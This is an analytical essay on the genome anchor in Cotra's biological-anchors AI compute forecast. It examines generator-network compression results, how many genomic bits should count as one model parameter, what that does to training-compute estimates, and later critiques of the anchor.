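The spatial code transferred between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the genomic bottleneck had failed. In *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, Barabási and Beynon (2021) trained networks on clothing images, then froze the first layer and retrained the second on digits. Ordinary networks stayed below 70% accuracy, while spatially coded ones reached 80 to 90%. Spatially coded first layers did better than the ordinary ones even without training on clothing, so part of the advantage came from the smooth patterns the code imposes on the weights.

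### Generated connections in a recurrent network

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to memory tasks in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. In the harder task, a network reads a string of bits and must report whether the last n contain an odd number of ones, for every n from 2 to N. The network is a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each, and it gains a module each time its accuracy on the current tasks exceeds 98%.

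Only the connections from one module to the next come from a generator. It takes the indices of the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module, and looks up ten learned values for each. Training passes gradients through the generated weights to the generator instead of alternating between the two networks.

With 80 neurons per module and N = 40, there are 38 sets of connections between modules, each with 6,400 weights, for a total of about 243,000. The generator and its learned labels have about 3,000 parameters in total, roughly 80 times fewer. The shared module and the output weights, which the generator does not produce, add about 13,000. Including them in both totals reduces the compression to about 16-fold.

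The generated networks solved tasks as hard as those solved by directly trained networks, and when their modules were small, they also tolerated random changes to their weights better. Their connections were regular. Three to seven components of a singular value decomposition, out of as many as 80, reproduced a generated weight matrix with 90% fidelity. The weights were also similar from one module to the next, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. This regularity suits the task, because every module can update the count of ones in the same way. Some generators took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

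### Why the result does not carry over to a large language model

No published work appears to have tested these methods on a language model. Compressing an 8-billion-parameter model a thousandfold would leave a generator with 8 million parameters. At 16 bits each, these would hold 128 million bits, or 0.016 bits per original parameter.

A generator cannot reproduce more bits of unpredictable information than its own description contains. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, a network memorized 25.1 million random bits, so a generator for it would have to be at least 25.1 million bits long. If a language model with 8 billion parameters held 0.1 bits per parameter about unrelated facts, it would hold 800 million bits about them, six times as many as the generator could hold. Networks in the biography experiments stored 2 bits per parameter, so 0.1 is a modest assumption. Recognizing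 digits requires no such store of facts, since Blier and Ollivier encoded MNIST's labels in a 4,100-bit message.

Images also suit generators because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the weights attached to them can vary smoothly with position. Language has no equivalent grid. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens, and a token's number gives little indication of its meaning. A generator could use learned labels, as Hamidi and colleagues did, but labels with ten 16-bit values per token would take up a sixth of the 128 million bits. Ten values are probably far too few, since the model itself uses 4,096 per token.

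Results from other compression methods suggest that the weights of language models are less redundant. Heavy pruning harms language models far more than it harms LeNet. Low-rank factorization also works poorly on them, whereas the generated matrices in the memory tasks had only a few important components. This evidence is indirect, because those methods mostly compress weights from ordinary training. A language model trained together with a generator from the beginning might end up with much more regular weights.

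A small generator could perhaps express a language model's knowledge of grammar and arithmetic compactly, because these follow rules, but most dates and names do not. Researchers could test the approach by training a generator with 8 million parameters to produce a large language model, then comparing the result with an ordinary 8-million-parameter model trained on the same text. If the generated model did no better, its extra weights would have added nothing, however high the compression factor.

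## Converting genomic bits into a parameter count

A generator network describes a large network in few bits, and the genome anchor is based on the same idea applied to brains. Estimating training computation from the anchor requires a parameter count, which depends on how many genomic bits correspond to one parameter.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra estimates the computation needed to train a model as

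training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. The central value is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the report's central estimate for the human brain.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For the genome anchor it runs from 3 × 10⁷ to 10⁹ seconds, or about 1 to 32 years, because natural selection judges a genome by how a whole life turns out. Epoch AI points out that the anchor makes sense only with such long horizons, since feedback on a genome is sparse.
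- P is the number of parameters, with a central value of 7.5 × 10⁸.
- K and α determine the number of data points, K × P^α, each of which lasts for one horizon.

Part 2 of the report sets α at about 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the data by 1.74. This value is a compromise between learning theory, which suggests that data should grow in proportion to parameters (α = 1), and the experiments considered there, which gave exponents from 0.37 to 1.39. K is a constant fitted to existing language models, and it also accounts for uncertainty about how many times training repeats the same data.

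The median result for the genome anchor is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions for K and α, so the median doesn't come from a single pair of values, but we can work backwards to a typical pair. The midpoint of the horizons on a logarithmic scale is 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, a little over five years. At that horizon, each data point takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the median compute is enough for 1.7 billion data points, or 2.3 per parameter. If α is 0.8, K is about 140.

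F does not depend on P in this calculation. Adding parameters to an ordinary network also adds computation at every step, but here F is fixed at the brain's level of computation, so extra parameters only increase the amount of data needed. A model with 750 million parameters would therefore perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, compared with Cotra's range of 0.1 to 1,000 for ordinary networks.

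Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of the parameter count, giving a range from 750,000 to 750 billion. The width of this range comes from a different estimate of how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model would be. Cotra concedes in a footnote that a more careful treatment would have to consider how human-designed architectures compare with the genome, and what fraction of the genome serves the relevant features of brain development.

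### Exchange rates and their effect on compute

One parameter per byte is an exchange rate of 8 bits. The general rule is

P = 6 × 10⁹ × f / b,

where b is the number of genomic bits counted as equal to one parameter and f is the share of the genome that counts. The table uses f = 1 and f = 0.1. The smaller value is close to a common estimate that natural selection preserves about 8% of human DNA, although some of that 8% has nothing to do with the brain. The last two columns divide the training compute by Cotra's median, with α = 0.8.

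| Bits per parameter (b) | Parameters, f = 1 | Parameters, f = 0.1 | Relative compute, f = 1 | Relative compute, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 375 million | 38 million | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 750 million | 75 million | 1 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.5 billion | 150 million | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| 3.6 | 1.7 billion | 167 million | 1.9 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 billion | 300 million | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 6 billion | 600 million | 5.3 | 0.84 |
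| 0.1 | 60 billion | 6 billion | 33 | 5.3 |

If each parameter holds fewer bits, the genome corresponds to more parameters, and the model takes more computation to train. Evidence that networks are highly compressible therefore raises the genome anchor's estimate. If the whole genome is counted, going from 8 bits per parameter to b bits multiplies the training compute by (8/b)^α. With α = 0.8, that factor is about 3 at 2 bits per parameter and about 33 at 0.1 bits.

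These factors are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. A thousandfold change in the parameter count changes the compute about 250-fold, so a factor of 3 makes little difference. A factor of 33 is noticeable, but it is no larger than the ratio between the longest and shortest horizons Cotra allows.

The factors of 3 and 33 look even smaller when converted into delays. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares forecast and measured growth in effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's report and a successor by Tom Davidson implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. At the forecast rate, a factor of 3 delays a training run by about ten months and a factor of 33 delays it by 2.7 years. At the measured rate, the delays are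 under six months and about a year and a half.

Revising the scaling law can matter more than changing 8 bits to 2. In a comment on nostalgebraist's (2022) link to the Chinchilla paper, Jacob Hilton noted that data appear to grow in proportion to parameters, so α is 1. He calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than the current ones would need ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated, since 100,000^0.2 is 10.

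The genome anchor's model is smaller than the leading language models of 2020, so the steeper exponent lowers this anchor's data requirement instead of raising it. If we hold the requirement fixed for a network the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), a network with 750 million parameters needs only a third as much data with α = 1 as it does with α = 0.8. But Chinchilla also used far more data per parameter than GPT-3. Replacing 2.3 data points per parameter with Chinchilla's 20 raises the anchor's compute almost ninefold. With α = 1, the exchange-rate factors also grow, from 3 to 4 at 2 bits per parameter and from 33 to 80 at 0.1 bits.

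It is doubtful whether Chinchilla's ratio applies when a data point is five years of experience instead of a token. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds it more likely than not that data should be proportional to parameters, but argues that the coefficient for horizon length would still be hard to estimate. The formula also multiplies the whole data requirement by H, although a network might learn many of its skills from much shorter stretches of experience.

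### Which kind of parameter to count

K and α describe ordinary networks, trained at 16 or 32 bits per weight without pruning. P in the formula must therefore count parameters of that kind, and b must be the number of bits each one contributes, which can be very different from the bits per weight in a compressed network.

Networks can work with 1.25 bits per weight, so 6 billion bits are enough for 4.8 billion weights. According to the formula that Maskey and colleagues fitted, each of these weights is equivalent to 0.31 full-precision parameters, so together they are equivalent to about 1.5 billion. The correct rate in this example is therefore 4 bits per parameter, and using 1.25 overstates the compute by a factor of 2.5.

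Pruning can cause the opposite error. In the smallest winning ticket for LeNet, each surviving weight takes about 10 bits, including its share of the mask, which would make the genome worth 600 million parameters. But the original network had 28 times as many weights, and finding the ticket required training all of them. The same description averages 0.37 bits per original weight, which would make the genome worth 16 billion parameters.

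The scaling law comes from language models trained on large amounts of text, so measurements of b should also come from such networks. That rules out the 0.37 bits from LeNet and the 0.1 bits in the table, which both come from digit classifiers.

### Cotra's two interpretations

Cotra gives two interpretations of the hypothesis. In the first, researchers who tried for two to five years could design an architecture with about 750 million parameters that is good enough for a transformative model. In the second, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how many of its training examples must have a long horizon.

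Cotra is quite sceptical that researchers could quickly design such an architecture. An ordinary network is generic and requires little understanding of the brain. Cutting its parameters by a factor of more than a million would be a large step towards conventional programming, in which people have to supply that understanding. If compact designs were easy to find, researchers would probably be using them already, because they would save a lot of computation. Even with the right design, gradient-based training might not be able to search the space of possible settings, or might need much more data per parameter than it does now.

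Cotra finds the interpretation based on long-horizon examples more plausible, but applying the anchor to mice gives evidence against both interpretations. Mice have about as many base pairs as humans, so the anchor also assigns them 750 million parameters. At 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and one hour-long data point per parameter, training would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which Cotra estimates would cost $2.25 million. Training an ordinary network a tenth the size of a mouse brain would cost about $200 million. In 2020, no model could learn a complex new game within several subjective minutes, despite various attempts, and Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

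The strength of that evidence depends on the number of bits per parameter. At 2 bits, the mouse-sized run costs $9 million, little enough that we might have expected someone to succeed. At 0.1 bits it costs $180 million, almost as much as the ordinary network, so the lack of success by 2020 is only weak evidence about the genome.

If the genome only limits how much a model must learn from long episodes, we can also count bits without converting them into parameters. Suppose all 6 billion bits have to come from the outcomes of episodes that end in either success or failure. Each outcome supplies at most one bit, so training needs at least 6 billion episodes, and more if it uses the feedback inefficiently. A smaller f would reduce this minimum, but b doesn't affect it. Cotra's formula gives 1.7 billion episodes, so each would have to supply about 3.5 bits, which requires a more detailed score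 than success or failure.

### Three roles for the genome

Whether an exchange rate means anything depends on which part of machine learning corresponds to the genome. The table sets out three possibilities.

| In biology | Genome as weights | Genome as a generator | Genome as settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | trained weights | trained weights of the generator | training code and its settings |
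| Adult synapses | the network's changing internal state | generated weights, adjusted by experience | trained weights |
| One lifetime | one episode during training | one trial of a generated network | a complete training run |
| Evolution | the training run | training the generator | research on learning algorithms |

#### The genome as weights

The strongest argument for treating the genome as weights is that both stay fixed while the system that uses them learns. A language model can get better at a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers could train a network over many simulated lifetimes and reward it for learning quickly in each one. The weights would then correspond to the genome, and the network's changing internal state would correspond to the synapses. This fits the anchor's assumption that a transformative model needs some ability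 that evolution selected for, such as learning from few examples.

The relative sizes are a problem. Cotra estimates that the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Even at the lower figure, with one byte per synapse, the synapses hold over 100,000 times as much information as the genome. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, objected that the recurrent networks people use tend to have more weights than state.

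Modern transformers narrow the gap because they store numbers for every token in their context. Llama-3.1-8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. At 16 bits per number, its full context of 131,072 tokens takes up 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the 16 gigabytes of weights. That is still very far from a ratio of 100,000 to 1, but the state can outgrow the weights without a new kind of architecture.

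Converting genomic bits into an equivalent number of weights makes sense here, because evolution stored what it learned in the genome just as training stores what it learns in weights. The scaling law is less certain to apply, because nobody has fitted it to networks with this much computation and state per parameter.

#### The genome as a generator

The argument that the genome acts as a generator is based on innate abilities, such as newborn deer being able to walk, and on the genomic bottleneck described earlier. The generator experiments show that compact rules can produce working networks, at least for simple tasks.

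Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of Cotra's report, objects that each short program must develop into a brain before anyone can evaluate it. Evolution had time for that, but engineers probably do not. Cotra's formula accounts for long trials by multiplying brain-scale computation by a horizon of years, but it assumes that the number of trials follows the scaling law for ordinary networks. There is little reason to expect this, since changing one generator parameter alters thousands of weights at once, which may make training much less efficient.

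Another objection is that a genome can't build anything by itself. It needs an egg cell, and in mammals a womb, much as a program needs an interpreter. A defender can reply that the same kind of womb works for every genome in a species, so the genetic variation must lie in the genome. This shows that the womb doesn't account for genetic differences between people, but it is weaker evidence about where the information shared by the whole species is stored. Engineers would have to supply their own decoder, which the genome's 6 billion bits don't include.

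The exchange rate between genomic bits and parameters should use the generator's own parameters rather than the weights it produces. The generator's own parameters come from training, so we can ask how many bits each one holds. If each holds 16 bits, the genome is worth 375 million of them. The number of weights a generator produces has no fixed relation to its own size, as the very different results for HalfCheetah and BeamRider showed.

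This undermines the bottom row of the exchange-rate table. Dividing the genome by 0.1 bits per parameter gives 60 billion parameters, but these are the weights of the generated network. Searching among compact generators is meant to require less data than fitting all those weights directly. Putting 60 billion into the scaling law assumes that the search saves no data, which contradicts the idea behind the anchor.

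#### The genome as settings of a learning algorithm

Byrnes compared one human lifetime to one complete training run. The adult's synapses correspond to the trained weights, since both hold what the system has learned. The genome corresponds to the architecture, learning rule and settings that researchers choose before training starts. In this analogy, nearly all the information in the final system comes from experience within a single run.

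The argument for this view is that people learn most of what makes them economically useful. No genome contains English, algebra or the rules of chess. Researchers also choose settings quite differently from how training finds weights. They run small experiments, study what went wrong and extrapolate, because a blind search through full-scale training runs would be far too expensive. Byrnes guessed that finding good settings might take 10 to 100 full runs, and stressed that the guess had no particular basis.

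The effect on compute is far larger than the effect of any exchange rate. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, so 10 to 100 lifetimes take 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The genome anchor's median is at least 30 million times higher. If artificial learning needs 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, the median adjustment in Cotra's lifetime anchor, the gap shrinks to a factor of at least 30,000.

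Cotra doubts that artificial systems can learn as efficiently as people. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play. People may need less experience partly because they are born with evolved knowledge, such as expectations about faces, language and the way objects move. To the extent that this is true, the genome contains more than the settings of a general learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts that instincts matter but thinks the weights correspond much more closely to the synapses than to the genome.

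The human genome is also much longer than a training recipe. A recipe without its data might take 100 kilobytes. The genome is 7,500 times as long, and even a tenth of it would be 750 times as long. The excess could be instructions for the rest of the body, innate knowledge, or a learning algorithm much more complicated than those in current use, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

In Byrnes's analogy, parameters correspond to synapses, and the genome is a recipe for producing the network. The length of a recipe does not determine the size of the network it produces, so dividing the genome's bits by 2, 8 or any other number of bits per parameter does not give a parameter count.

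### Later assessments of the anchor

The 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten describes the genome anchor as stranger in many ways than counting all the computation in evolutionary history. It points to the Japanese canopy plant, whose genome is about fifty times larger than ours. Cotra's rule would give the plant 37.5 billion parameters, and the scaling law would call for 23 times as much data as for the human genome. The review's other objection is that DNA that shapes the kidneys has no clear bearing on intelligence. Both are good objections to using raw genome size. They are weaker against an estimate that counts only the part relevant to the brain, but nobody has a reliable value for that fraction, f.

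In later work on a more direct way to forecast AI, Epoch AI criticizes the whole model as highly complex, with so many free variables that it yields a very broad range of compute requirements. The exchange rate between genomic bits and parameters is another such variable. A more precise rate would not narrow the range much while the horizon and the role of the genome remain unsettled.

The choice of anchor turned out to matter less than other parts of the forecast. According to the 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, the largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year but later measurements put at about 200%. The retrospective also reports that keeping only the anchor based on the brain's computation, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimates. Cotra gave the genome anchor only 10% weight, so correcting its parameter count changes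 the final forecast even less.

### Common errors in the conversion

People often confuse bits with bytes. The Astral Codex Ten review introduces the genome anchor by treating each bit of the genome as a parameter, but gives the total as 7.5 × 10⁸, which is the number of bytes. At one bit per parameter, the total would be 6 × 10⁹, and training would take 5.3 times as much compute. A related mistake is to count each base pair as a byte, which makes the genome 3 gigabytes instead of 750 megabytes.

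Another error is to assume that a trained network holds as much information as it can. The 3.6 bits per parameter in the table are the most that small networks could store when researchers filled them with random data. Using that number for b assumes that the networks behind the scaling law were also full. If they held only 2 bits per parameter, the genome would be worth 3 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion.

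Removing redundancy from only the genome or only the network is also a mistake. If a 16-bit weight holds only 2 bits of useful information, the genome's 6 billion bits correspond to 3 billion parameters. But much of the genome consists of repeats and sequences with no known function, and if only a tenth of it counts, the figure falls to 300 million. Relative to Cotra's original 750 million parameters, which assumes 8 bits per parameter, correcting only the network triples the compute, correcting only the genome cuts it to about a sixth, and correcting both roughly halves it. With f = 0.1, the two corrections cancel exactly at 0.8 bits per parameter.
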